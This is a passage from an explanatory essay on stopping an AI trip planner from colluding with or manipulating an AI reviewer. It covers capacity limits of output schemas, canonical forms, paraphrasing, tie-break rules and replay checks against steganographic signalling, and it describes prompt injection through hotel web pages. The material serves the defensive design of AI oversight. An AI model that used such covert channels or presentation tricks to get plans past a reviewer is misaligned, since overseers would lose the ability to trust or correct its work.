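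A less accurate reviewer can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation. Suppose the planner and reviewer each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the formula gives a 9.8% chance that both accept the same false claim. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but if the new reviewer accepts 25% of false claims, it rises to 9.5%. A company should therefore not accept a much weaker reviewer just to get one from another family. If two candidates are about equally accurate, the one from another family is the better choice.

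### No memory across reviews

A reviewer that starts each review afresh can't learn a convention from experience. Clearing the conversation isn't enough to ensure a fresh start, because examples of earlier reviews in the reviewer's prompt, or retraining on old plans, would also give it a memory. Returning a plan for changes creates a short history too, unless a fresh copy of the reviewer handles the new version. That copy won't know what the first one objected to, so it may miss a problem that the planner has only disguised.

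The main drawback is that the reviewer can't see patterns across plans. Four trips to Lisbon in a month might each stay within the €160 hotel cap but together suggest that someone is commuting at the company's expense. Ordinary software can keep running totals without interpreting the plans, and a separate auditor that never replies to the planner can examine the whole series, though it would probably notice the pattern only after the first few trips.

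A reviewer that forgets past reviews is also more predictable. A planner that remembers the reviewer's verdicts could gradually learn which presentation works best, while the reviewer never learns to resist it. Designers could clear the planner's memory too, but it would then lose the traveller's preferences, such as a dislike of early flights. They could instead store those preferences as fixed settings, without any record of past verdicts.

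### Separate rewards and less feedback

In Lewis's game, both players learn from the same successes. Designers can avoid this by training the planner to complete trips and the reviewer to reach correct verdicts, and by never training them together on a shared score. Joint training would amount to a very long signalling game. Schroeder de Witt notes that an outsider generally can't predict which convention such training will produce, because it can depend on chance and on the models' starting points. However, separately trained components may work together less smoothly, and the planner may waste time on plans that the reviewer was always going to reject.

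The reviewer also shouldn't find out whether its verdict satisfied the planner or whether the trip went ahead. It still needs some feedback to improve, so developers can update it between releases using plans that people have judged independently. This is slower and more expensive than learning from every trip, and the human judges can make mistakes.

Limiting what the planner learns is harder, because explanations help it fix rejected plans. A compromise is to let the reviewer choose from a fixed list of reasons, such as "hotel over the cap" or "no business purpose". A short list reveals much less than free text, though it will sometimes lack the reason that would have helped the planner. But the planner still needs the verdict, and if its goal is approval, a bare yes or no is enough to reinforce whatever it did last, just as success or failure was enough for the players with their urns.

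## What do structured-output constraints block, and what do they leave open?

A reviewer that must pick its reasons from a fixed list already follows a simple schema. Designers can give the planner a fuller schema that covers every step of its plan. A schema makes plans easy for software to read, and it can also help an information barrier. If it limits what every field can contain, the number of possible plans is finite and designers can count them.

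### Removing tokens before the model chooses

Constrained decoding enforces a schema while the model is writing. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how constrained decoding limits that choice:

1. Before the model writes anything, the software compiles the schema into an automaton. This is a set of states, each standing for a position in the output (such as "inside the priority field"), with rules for moving between them.
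2. For each state, the software works out which tokens could come next and still lead to a valid output. This set is the state's mask.
3. Whenever the model scores its vocabulary, the software looks up the current mask and rules out every other token.
4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, moves the automaton to its next state and repeats.

Formats that allow unlimited nesting, such as lists inside lists, need a context-free grammar and a parser that tracks which brackets are still open, but the masking works the same way.

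*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the arithmetic for the third and fourth steps. If ℓ(v) is the model's score for token *v* and A is the set of permitted tokens, the probability of choosing a permitted token is

q(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)), summed over every token *w* in A

and the probability of any other token is zero. Suppose a priority must be "high", "medium" or "low", and each word is a single token. The model gives them probabilities of 30%, 15% and 5%, and the other 50% goes to words such as "urgent". Masking removes that half and doubles the rest, to 60%, 30% and 10%.

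The rescaling preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step, but it can distort the relative probabilities of whole answers. Suppose the list permits only Hotel Lisboa and Casa Azul, but the planner's most likely choice is Hotel Tejo. Without the mask, the planner starts with "Hotel" 90% of the time and follows it with "Lisboa" in only 1% of those cases. It writes "Casa Azul" the other 10% of the time, so it chooses Casa Azul about 11 times as often as Hotel Lisboa. The mask still permits "Hotel" as a first word, so the planner writes it 90% of the time and then has to finish with "Lisboa". The plan now names Hotel Lisboa 90% of the time, and nothing in it shows that the planner would rarely have chosen that hotel without the mask.

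Speed is now only a minor objection to constrained decoding. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that the popular engine XGrammar compiled each schema in 4–8 milliseconds and slowed most models by less than 4%. Another engine, Outlines, took two to five seconds per schema on average. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports a method that computes masks for JSON up to 30 times faster than earlier methods.

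### Checking the plan afterwards

The alternative is to let the planner write freely, check the result against the schema, and reject it or ask again if it fails. In the hotel example, asking again without feedback would preserve the planner's real preference, because the planner would end up with Casa Azul 92% of the time, but this would take about nine attempts on average.

Capable models usually need far fewer. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) put a schema in the prompts of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, checked every answer and returned any error to the model up to three times. About 76% of first attempts passed, and 948 of 973 runs completed all three stages. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 475 first attempts because it wrapped its JSON in markdown, but 451 of those tasks passed after retries. In the other 24, the markdown had hidden an over-long field, so this second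 fault was missing from the first error message.

Retries let information flow from the checker back to the planner. One of Verma's checks appeared nowhere in the prompt, so only the error messages revealed it to the models. That is harmless for a formatting rule, but not for a rule that should be hidden from the planner. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) avoids the problem by calling the planner once per request. If the plan fails a check, the system stops and sends nothing back, so the planner can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. However, a misplaced comma can also end the request. Constrained decoding makes a single attempt more practical because it prevents most such errors.

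A barrier should still check the plan even after constrained decoding, for two reasons. First, some rules involve several fields at once, such as a return date that has to fall after the outward one. Verma notes that JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, has no equivalent for these checks, and that software can't enforce them during decoding. Second, constrained decoding works only if the software running the planner applies the mask properly, whereas a check on the reviewer's side of the barrier works however the plan was produced.

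### Membership, and nothing more

Structured-output constraints guarantee only that the output conforms to the schema, provided that decoding finishes and the engine has no bugs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Decode-Time Grammars* that the constraints don't guarantee that the output will be complete or have the right meaning.

According to Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, both titled *Structured outputs*, a response may break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit. A refusal is free text that the planner wrote, so if the software passes it to the reviewer to explain why there is no plan, it bypasses every restriction on the fields. A filter should replace any output that fails the schema with one fixed message, such as "no valid plan".

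Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values from a fixed list, so "Book taxi" might arrive as "Book Taxi". A program that ignores case when comparing values will accept both, but a reviewer that reads the original text can tell them apart. The filter should therefore pass on its own copy of the listed value.

A plan can satisfy a schema and still be false, unwise or dishonestly explained. If the schema requires a price between €0 and €160, the planner can enter €140 for a room that costs €175. If it requires a reason from a list, the planner can choose "close to the client" for a hotel it picked because of an instruction on the hotel's website.

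Chavan's experiments show that a valid output can be far from correct. With five small models and 14 tasks, constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs to 100%, from as low as 79%. One task required a web search followed by an email. The smallest model called only the search tool, with and without constraints, and its answer was valid because the schema required at least one call. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Similarly, a plan for Lisbon that never sends the manager the itinerary would satisfy a schema that requires only a list of steps.

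Forcing a model to fit a schema can make its mistakes harder to spot. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that small models produced more valid outputs under a hard schema, but a larger share of their errors were wrong answers in valid form. Retries triggered by validation can't fix these errors because the outputs pass. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) recommends reporting validity and correctness separately, since its automatic scoring flagged many valid outputs, especially when models extracted facts or answered compliance questions, a category that includes checking a plan against company rules.

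### What each kind of field can carry

The most that a field can carry is log₂ of the number of values the reviewer could see in it:

| Field | What the constraint blocks | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Hedges, comments and any third answer | 1 bit |
| Fixed list of *n* values | Anything not on the list | log₂ *n* bits, or 3 for eight tools |
| Number with a range | Words, and values outside the range | log₂ of the number of values, or 7.3 bits for whole euros from 0 to 160 |
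| List of up to *k* items | Items of the wrong type, and extra items | For up to five items from eight values, 15.2 bits |
| Optional field | Nothing beyond what its type blocks | One extra value, "absent", so an optional choice of eight carries 3.2 bits instead of 3 |
| Free text | Only text over the length limit, if there is one | About 6.6 bits per printable character |

The precision of a number matters as much as its range. A price up to €160 can carry 14 bits if it is given in cents, nearly twice as much as in whole euros. The length of a list also carries information, so the figure for up to five items is slightly higher than the 15 bits for exactly five.

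Designers also need to check which limits their provider enforces. OpenAI supports minimums and maximums for numbers and list lengths. Anthropic does not support ranges for numbers or maximum lengths for lists or strings, although simple patterns can limit short strings. A field that has a limit in the schema may therefore be unlimited in practice until a later check enforces one.

Other features close gaps that the table omits. Both companies require schemas to forbid extra fields, and both write fields in a fixed order. If the planner could choose the order of a step's five fields, that order could carry 6.9 bits. OpenAI makes every field compulsory, so a planner with nothing to enter writes "null". Anthropic allows up to 24 optional fields per request, because each one roughly doubles part of the compiled grammar. The limit is meant to keep compilation fast, but it also means the planner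 can send at most 24 bits by including or omitting fields.

The list of allowed values can change with each request. Zhang and colleagues build parts of the grammar while the model is writing, so that a program can refer only to things that exist. In one example, a small model had to name an object in a program. An ordinary grammar allowed 32,451 first tokens, or about 15 bits of choice, and the model invented a name. The tighter grammar allowed only objects that the program had already declared. In tests on database queries, the method raised the share of queries that gave the right result from 76% to 100%. It ran 11–18% slower than XGrammar. A travel system could use the same idea to accept only hotels that its own search had returned, which would stop the planner from inventing a hotel but still let it choose among the real ones.

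Zhang and colleagues also measure how much freedom a grammar leaves by adding up log₂ of the number of permitted tokens at each step of a finished output. A fixed phrase scores zero. Designers can use the score as a warning, but it isn't the same as a plan's capacity to carry hidden information. A model can often write one word as a single token or as several shorter ones, and that choice raises the score even though the reviewer sees the same word.

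An overly strict rule can add a choice by blocking the obvious answer. One of Verma's schemas required identifiers to start with a letter. When a model had to label something whose name was a street address, it wrote "888_7th_avenue", which failed. The label "building_888_7th_avenue" would have passed, as would many others, and the instructions didn't specify which to use. In a plan, it's safer for trusted software to assign the labels.

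### Counting the trip's plans

Suppose the schema for the Lisbon trip requires exactly five steps. Each step names one of eight tools and one of three priorities, and has no other fields. That gives 8 × 3 = 24 possible steps and 24⁵ = 7,962,624 possible plans, so one plan can carry at most about 22.9 bits.

If the order of the steps doesn't matter, the filter can sort them, for example alphabetically. The reviewer then learns only how many times each kind of step occurs. The number of ways to choose five items from 24 kinds, with repeats allowed and order ignored, is

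(28 × 27 × 26 × 25 × 24) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 98,280

which is 16.6 bits. Sorting therefore removes about 6.3 bits. The figure is a little below the 6.9 bits that the order of five different steps could carry, because swapping two identical steps makes no visible difference.

Most of these plans are useless, such as one that sends five emails and books nothing. Suppose the filter also insists on the tools that this trip needs, which are two flights, a hotel, a taxi and an email. Only the priorities then remain free. The two flights can have six combinations of priorities once sorted, and the other three steps have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so 6 × 27 = 162 plans are left:

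| Schema | Possible plans | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps in any order | 7,962,624 | 22.9 bits |
| The same, sorted | 98,280 | 16.6 bits |
| Sorted, with the tools fixed | 162 | 7.3 bits |
| Sorted, with the tools fixed and no priorities | 1 | 0 bits |

The last row is an extreme case, since the reviewer learns nothing from a plan that can't vary. A real plan also needs dates, prices and a choice of hotel, and each of these raises the ceiling again unless trusted software fills it in. The priorities account for everything left in the third row, but the reviewer doesn't need them because the travel rules never mention them.

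Now add a single box for a reason, with room for 200 characters. A standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, including the space, so the box can carry up to

200 × log₂ 95 ≈ 1,314 bits

This is 57 times the ceiling for all five steps in any order. Shortening the text box reduces its capacity only in proportion to its length, and 50 characters still allow 328 bits. Trimming the lists of tools and priorities barely changes the total if one free-text box remains.

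These figures are ceilings that no one has reached. Reaching 1,314 bits would take a box full of random characters, which any inspector would notice, and a reviewer that knew how to read them. The ceiling is useful because it holds no matter what the planner and reviewer have in common. But it applies to a single plan, and the ceilings for successive plans add up.

In experiments, Tailor found that fixing the structure of messages made hidden information harder to recover, but the improvement levelled off because agents could still choose between valid plans with different meanings.

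### Less room for instructions

A schema defends better against prompt injection than against signalling. An injected instruction has to reach the reviewer as words, and a planner that can enter only a date, a price and a tool from a list has no field for a command copied from a hotel's web page. Costa and colleagues' system FIDES uses constrained decoding this way to limit what a model that reads untrusted text can pass on.

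The protection depends on how tightly each field is restricted. A schema can check the format of an email or web address, but the address can still contain words. The options in a fixed list can also contain words, and the designer doesn't always write them. If the list of hotels comes from a booking site, whoever names a hotel on that site can write text that the reviewer will read. The filter can instead show the reviewer a number for each hotel, along with facts such as price and distance taken from a source the company trusts. The reviewer then loses any information in the name, but it rarely needs the name to apply the rules.

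Keeping commands away from the reviewer also doesn't protect the planner, which still reads the web page. Girrens and Wang point out that an attack doesn't have to contain an instruction. If an attacker plants a false bank account number in an invoice, an agent that follows its user's wishes exactly can still pay the attacker. The number has the right format, so the schema accepts it. In the trip example, a page might persuade the planner to book a particular hotel, and the plan would look like any other. The reviewer would have to notice the problem from the facts, such as a price well above that of similar hotels nearby.

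### Does a strict format make plans worse?

Researchers have argued since at least 2024 about whether models reason worse when they have to write in a strict format. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), an influential early study, used simple formats with one field for reasoning and another for the answer. It prompted a long search for the cause of the losses in reasoning performance, and the newest results on the cause conflict.

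Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. All six open-weight models did worse on average in the reasoning tests when they had to use JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three models on school mathematics and found that asking for JSON barely lowered scores, but enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points in Qwen3-8B, 4.4 in gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so they may both be right. A designer can't infer the loss for one planner from the result for another.

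Newer commercial models mostly no longer lose accuracy when asked for a format. Three of the four that Lee and colleagues tested did about as well with a format as without one, or better. But GPT-5.4-nano, one of the four, lost 59 points in mathematics when the software enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the equation. It did fine with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered few other formats.

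Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much accuracy a model loses to structured output depends on how close it is to its limits. On hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of space before finishing. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on still harder problems. Yet Lee and colleagues saw no loss in Haiku 4.5 on a similar set of problems. The most likely explanation is that their schema was simple, while Fan's instructions ran to 1,774 characters and asked for the known values, the approach and a check of every step. Fan also found that accuracy fell further with more complex schemas. This is good news for barriers, since a schema that leaves a planner little room to signal will often be short.

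Strict formats can also help. Constrained decoding made Chavan's small models more accurate, in one case raising accuracy from 78% to 99%, because many of their mistakes had been formatting errors, such as prices written as text. Chavan's tasks involved filling in forms, whereas Fan's required long reasoning, and planning a trip involves some of both.

The best-supported remedy is to let the model think before it has to follow the required format. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then rewrite the answer in that format. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two, but it required a second call to the model. Fan used much the same method to recover 80–87% of the accuracy lost in two weaker models. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes a related method, in which the model writes a free draft and then produces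 the final version under constrained decoding, with the draft in view. Commercial services make this easy. Anthropic, for example, applies the grammar to the final answer and leaves the model's thinking unconstrained.

Designers should avoid making the planner fill in the form straight away. When Fan made the older GPT-4o-mini answer through a function call, it wrote almost no reasoning and its score fell from 60% to 10%. A grammar that is active too early can also cut the planner off from its tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that in some systems a schema prevents the model from writing a tool call, so the planner couldn't look up a flight it needed to check. The planner should finish its research before it writes the plan.

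Letting the planner reason before it writes the structured plan fits well with an information barrier, provided the reviewer doesn't see the reasoning. That reasoning is free text, often much longer than the plan, and passing it to the reviewer "for context" would bypass the schema's limits on what the planner can send.

### Should the reviewer lose the reasons?

The planner can work with a tight schema if it can reason outside it. It's less clear that the reviewer can work with one, because the studies of format measured models writing the output, not models judging it. The argument about reasons therefore rests on weaker evidence.

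The case for keeping free-text explanations is that some rules depend on purpose. A taxi from the airport looks like a luxury until the reviewer reads "late arrival", and a reviewer that never gets an explanation may reject good plans or approve everything within the caps. A list of approved reasons is safer than free text, but it can make matters worse when none of them fits, because a planner with an unusual but good reason would have to give a false one. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values to fit a schema when the input has nothing to do with it.

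However, a reason from a planner that isn't fully trusted is weak evidence, because it may be wrong or written to persuade, and the reviewer usually can't check it. Anthropic's tests of its reviewer for Claude Code suggest that the user's own request is more useful context than the agent's prose, and a barrier can deliver that request to the reviewer without sending it through the planner. The employee's own words, "I have to meet a client in Lisbon on 10 March", explain the purpose of the trip better than anything the planner could add.

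That leaves the choices the planner made itself, such as the taxi. Many of its reasons for these can be given as facts. An arrival time gives the reviewer the same information as "late arrival", and software can check it against the airline's timetable. When a reason can't be given as a fact, the planner can choose from a list of, for example, eight reasons plus "none of these", which sends the plan to a person. Five such fields can carry at most 15.8 bits, compared with 1,314 for one free-text field. A person has to read each exception, so this works only if the list covers most trips.

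I would expect most routine plans to survive the loss of free text, and unusual ones to suffer.

Designers can test whether the reviewer needs the planner's reasons by giving it the same past plans with and without those reasons, and comparing its verdicts with those of people who know all the facts. Where leaving out the reasons leads to a wrong verdict, designers can look for the missing fact and add a field for it.

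## What do canonical forms, rewriting and public tie-break rules add?

Even within a tight schema, a planner can usually write the same trip in several ways and choose among several equally good trips. Three further defences reduce this freedom, each more than the last. A canonical form is a single agreed way of writing all plans that count as equivalent, which removes meaningless differences. Rewriting by another model replaces the planner's wording but keeps the plan it chose. A public tie-break rule picks one of several equally acceptable plans, so the planner doesn't choose. All three require somebody to decide which differences between plans matter.

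### One way to write each plan

Suppose the planner can write a date as "9 March" or "09/03", and a price as 140 or 140.00. The reviewer doesn't need to know which it chose, so a trusted program, the canonicaliser, can convert every version to the same one. If p ~ q means that plans p and q are equivalent, the canonical form is a function c for which

c(p) = c(q) exactly when p ~ q

Because the reviewer sees only c(p), the planner can signal only by choosing between groups of equivalent plans. This lowers the ceiling from log₂ of the number of plans to log₂ of the number of groups. The Lisbon trip had four acceptable itineraries, each of which the planner could list in 24 orders, giving 96 plans. If the canonicaliser sorts the steps by date and then by tool, four groups remain and the ceiling drops from 6.6 bits to 2.

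Some differences in how a message is encoded never mean anything to a legitimate reader. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, describes software from the vendor Enclawed that checks everything an agent sends out of a system. Its canonicaliser strips invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and puts JSON fields in a fixed order. In Metere's tests, no information hidden in these features survived. A company can switch on this cleaning immediately because it changes nothing a person would see.

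Other differences call for judgement. In an example from Tailor, the canonical form turns the action "notify" into "report". That is harmless only if both names stand for the same action, and someone who knows the tools has to confirm that. The order of steps can matter too. A planner might book the last room in Lisbon before buying a flight it can't cancel, and a canonicaliser that put the flight first would remove that precaution.

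Deciding whether two plans are equivalent can also be hard for a computer. *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2013) considers plans that assign people to the steps of a workflow, and saves effort by keeping only one plan from each group of interchangeable ones. Because testing for interchangeability may be hard, it uses a stricter relation that a computer can check quickly but that treats some interchangeable plans as different. Under the strictest relation, every plan is equivalent only to itself.

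A barrier can make the same compromise by using a stricter relation, which never merges two plans that really differ but leaves the planner some room to signal. If the canonicaliser could only sort the 24 orders into three groups of eight, the trip would have 4 × 3 = 12 groups and a ceiling of 3.6 bits instead of 2.

As with any filter, the system must then carry out the version that the reviewer approved. Tailor treats any change to a message after its check, including an edit by a human reviewer, as a serious design defect unless the system checks the message again.

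### Rewriting by another model

A canonicaliser can't reliably reduce a sentence such as "the client is important and the flight lands late" to one standard form, because nobody can list all the ways to say it. If the reviewer needs free text, a second model can restate it in different words.

Metere's software offers two ways of doing this. One is an ordinary program that replaces each listed synonym, contraction and passive construction with a standard version. In tests on four channels of this kind, it cut a receiver's accuracy in recovering hidden bits from nearly 100% to 51.6%, about what guessing would give. But the program only handles variations on its list. The other option has a language model rephrase the whole message, which should also remove habits of phrasing that no list covers. Metere did not measure this option, because a model's output varies from run to run. It also takes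 time and money, and instructions in the text may take over the model. If the model is unavailable, Metere's software sends the original text, whereas a barrier between planner and reviewer should send nothing.

Rewriting every message disrupts hidden messages much better than rewriting only suspicious ones. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) hid messages in the word choices of text from two small open models, then tried to stop a receiver who knew the code from reading them. Rewriting every text prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages. Rewriting only the texts flagged by a detector, with its threshold set to keep false alarms low, prevented full recovery of just one. A more sensitive threshold gave better protection but altered 35 of 104 innocent texts. Since a plan's reasons are short and their style doesn't matter, designers lose little by rewriting all of them.

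Dimgba and Williams acknowledge that preventing *full* recovery of a message is a modest standard. A receiver may still recover part of it, which can be enough for a yes-or-no hint.

Rewriting also preserves meaning, which can itself carry a signal. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) reports tests on summaries of people's finances and jobs. When the hidden message depended on what a summary said, paraphrasing barely reduced the receiver's accuracy. A more aggressive paraphraser disrupted more of the signals, but it also dropped details such as high expenses, which made the model judging the summaries more likely to accept. A plan reviewer could have the same problem. If "€175 a night, over the cap" became "a comfortable hotel nearby", the rewriter would have made a bad plan more likely to be approved, even if the planner had not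 tried to hide anything.

A safer kind of rewriting turns free text into fixed fields. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) proposes a "language converter" between a user's assistant and outside agents. It reduces whatever an outside agent writes to a closed set of fields and values, which an ordinary program checks, so the outside agent doesn't have to cooperate. Persuasion can't get through because no field can express it. According to the paper, this won't work for a general search assistant, whose job is to read web pages, but is feasible in a narrow domain such as travel planning. Even there, the converter still passes on the outside agent's choice of hotel.

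### A public rule for ties

Suppose the four Lisbon itineraries are equally good. A tie-break rule could take the lowest total price, then the earliest arrival, then the lowest booking number. Once the request, the available options and the rule are all fixed, only one plan is possible:

H(plan | request, options, rule) = 0

Nothing else the planner knows can affect the result, so the remaining 2 bits disappear.

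The planner mustn't supply the list of options. A planner that can't choose among four itineraries could still leave some out of its report, or claim that only one was available. The filter should get flights and hotels directly from the booking service and apply the tie-break rule itself. The planner still decides what to search for, such as hotels within ten minutes of the client, so designers need to restrict the search settings too.

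Exact ties are rare, because one hotel is usually a few euros cheaper or a few minutes closer. Designers can count near-ties as ties, but this doesn't sort hotels into clear groups. If prices within €20 of each other count as tied, €120 ties with €135 and €135 ties with €150, but €120 doesn't tie with €150. Fixed price bands avoid this problem. Suppose the eight hotels near the client fall into two bands of four, and the rule takes the closest hotel in the chosen band. The planner now chooses only the band, so its choice can carry 1 bit instead of 3. The company may pay slightly more than it would for another hotel in the same band.

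The main drawback of tie-break rules is that wider bands, which treat more options as tied, leave less room for the planner's judgement as well as for signalling. If a single band covers every option, the rule determines the whole trip. Designers need the planner most for choices that are hard to reduce to a rule, and those choices also give it the most room to signal.

A tie-break rule based on booking numbers or names has another weakness, because a hotel could change its name to win ties. A random draw avoids that if the planner can't influence it. The draw has to come after the planner submits its proposal, and the planner can't be allowed to keep resubmitting until it likes the result. Tailor's protocol takes its random numbers from a public schedule for this reason.

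### Why uniqueness and outside randomness work

A choice conveys nothing if the reviewer is equally likely to see each result whatever the planner does. Suppose there are *M* equivalent plans, numbered from 0 to M − 1, and the planner submits number *i*. The filter draws a random number *r* from the same range, with every value equally likely, and passes on plan j = (i + r) mod M, counting on from 0 again after M − 1. Then for every *i* and *j*

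P(j | i) = P( r = (j − i) mod M ) = 1/M

The result has the same probability distribution whichever plan the planner submitted, so *j* carries no information about *i*. A fixed rule achieves this more simply, because the reviewer sees the same plan every time. Randomness that the planner supplies would not help, because the planner could choose the numbers to convey its message.

Cryptographers have used both methods against the subliminal channels that Simmons discovered. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, tackled Simmons's arms-control problem, in which a host country wants to be sure that a sensor's proof of authenticity carries nothing else. Desmedt's solution is an *active* warden, who changes the messages as well as reading them. In simplified form:

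1. The sender chooses a number *t* and gives the warden a number X computed from it.
2. The warden chooses t′ at random, computes X′ from it in much the same way, and passes on X · X′ (mod *n*).
3. The receiver asks the sender a random question.
4. The sender gives the warden an answer Y. The warden checks it and passes on t′ · Y (mod *n*).

The receiver's test still works because the warden's factor affects both numbers consistently. But the sender can no longer signal through its choice of *t*, because multiplying by a random factor scrambles it, just as adding *r* scrambled *i*. The receiver could also signal to the sender through its questions, so a fuller version has the warden mix random bits into those. The sender can still hide a little information in its public key, but Desmedt considers this strongly limited because the key never changes.

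*Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) extended the idea to a user whose own computer may have been tampered with. A reverse firewall sits between that computer and the outside world and alters messages in both directions. It has to keep the protocol working, preserve its security and prevent leaks. It prevents leaks if an outsider who sees the messages it sends out cannot tell whether they came from a tampered computer or an honest one. Applied to plans, this test would require that nobody could tell a signalling planner from an honest one by looking at what the filter lets through.

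The firewall has no access to the user's secrets, and users can place several in a row, where only one needs to be good. This would be useful for agents too, since a company could use filters from two suppliers. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz contrast their method with earlier work by Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, who removed the sender's "freedom of choice" with encryption that gives each message only one valid form.

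However, no reverse firewall can block what the protocol has to deliver. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz give the example of a commitment scheme, in which one party seals a message and later reveals it to another. A firewall can't both let the message through and stop the sender from using it to leak information. The same applies to the choice of hotel whenever the reviewer has to see it and no rule determines it.

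#### Uniqueness in a game of poker

Two poker players who secretly tell each other their cards have a large advantage. Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, asked how people could play over a network without being able to cheat this way. This seemed paradoxical because secure protocols need a lot of randomness, and enough randomness makes hidden messages impossible to detect. Their solution prevents hidden messages without having to detect them.

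The protocol has two phases. All the randomness comes in the first phase, before anyone has cards, so the cheats have no secrets about the game to share. Sealed envelopes give each player random numbers that no accomplice can know. The second phase is deterministic and has a property called *verifiable uniqueness*, which means that a player who has chosen a move can send only one message without making every honest player stop the game.

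Players can still communicate through their moves. A bet reveals something about the player's cards to everyone, and two cheats can agree beforehand on what a particular bet means. Lepinski and colleagues accept this because it is part of the game. They also proved that their method works only if the game is finite, some physically private channel exists (here, the envelopes), and every move is public. In ordinary poker, everyone sees which cards a player exchanges. If the others saw only *how many* cards the player exchanged, no such protocol could exist.

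Poker suggests two rules for plan review. Any randomness the planner uses should be fixed before the planner learns anything worth signalling, and a trusted program should be able to see every choice the planner makes. Alwen, Katz and colleagues note in *Collusion-Preserving Computation* that collusion-free protocols are impossible in general when every pair of parties has a direct connection, which is another reason to route everything between planner and reviewer through the filter.

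These proofs depend on arithmetic, so they don't carry over directly to plans. Desmedt's warden can multiply any valid number by a random factor and always get another valid number. A hotel booking can't be randomized this way, so a filter can only replace a plan with another that is known to be equivalent, which brings back the problem of deciding whether two plans are equivalent.

#### Replaying a language model

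Uniqueness is easier to apply to the model's own randomness. A language model's software picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. If the company fixes the seed, the same model should write the same text from the same prompt. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used this against an attacker who controls a company's servers and hides stolen data in the model's answers. A separate computer replays the work and checks whether the model would plausibly have chosen each token with that seed. Tiny differences in how computers round numbers prevent a perfect match, but on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the information the attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible. Cryptographic proof would be stronger, but Rinberg and colleagues say it would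 take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for a model the size of Llama 2.

Replay shows that the planner's model wrote the plan, and that nobody ran the model repeatedly and kept the most useful result. It doesn't protect against a signal that comes from the model itself, as Rinberg and colleagues say of a model that leaks by design. Replay would reproduce that signal exactly and confirm it as the model's own output.

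### An admission check for agents' messages

Tailor combines most of these defences in a protocol called CLBC. An agent's message has no effect until a small program, the verifier, admits it. Each message arrives with its tool calls, its timing and other details. The verifier puts all of this in canonical form and then checks that

- the message follows the current policy
- any random choice used the public random numbers scheduled for that turn
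- the message links correctly to the ones already admitted
- its underlying content fits the schema
- every field is in canonical form
- a cryptographic proof or similar certificate ties all of this together.

If any check fails, the verifier rejects the message and gives a fixed reason code.

Tailor then proves a limit on what the admitted messages can reveal. Let S be the secret, T the admitted messages, A the information that the agents may use, and R the public random numbers. Zₜ is the underlying content of message *t*, before the software puts it into words. The limit is

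I(S; T | A, R) ≤ Σ I(S; Zₜ | Cₜ) + Σ ρₜ, summed over every message *t*

Here I(S; T | A, R) is the number of bits that T reveals about S to someone who already knows A and R, and Cₜ stands for A, R and the earlier messages. The last term, ρₜ, is a declared allowance for channels that the verifier doesn't fully close:

ρₜ = timing + tool use + tokenisation + effects on the environment

In the proof, the message depends only on A, R, Zₜ and whatever passes through the leftover channels, so it can't reveal more about the secret than those do. If the content of each plan can carry 2 bits and designers allow 0.5 bits per plan for everything else, fifty plans can reveal at most 50 × 2.5 = 125 bits. If a tie-break rule fixes the content, the limit falls to 25 bits.

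However, the allowance is an assumption that the protocol doesn't measure. If designers overlook a channel or set its allowance too low, the formula's result is no longer a limit. Lampson's list of leaks has the same problem, but writing down the allowances at least lets other people question them.

#### What Tailor measured

Tailor's experiments test how well a program can recover the secret from the messages. Such a program is called a decoder, D, and its *advantage* is

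Adv = Pr[ D(T) = S ] − maxₛ Pr[ S = s ]

A decoder's advantage is how much more often it is right than someone who ignores the messages and always guesses the most likely secret. With four equally likely secrets, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so a decoder that was right 56.5% of the time would have an advantage of 0.315. Smith's measure of leakage uses the same two probabilities but assumes the best possible decoder, so the advantage of any real decoder can only underestimate the leak.

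Tailor gives these averages for simpler defences, each without the full protocol:

| Defence | Decoder advantage | Tasks exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw messages) | 0.315 | 62.5% |
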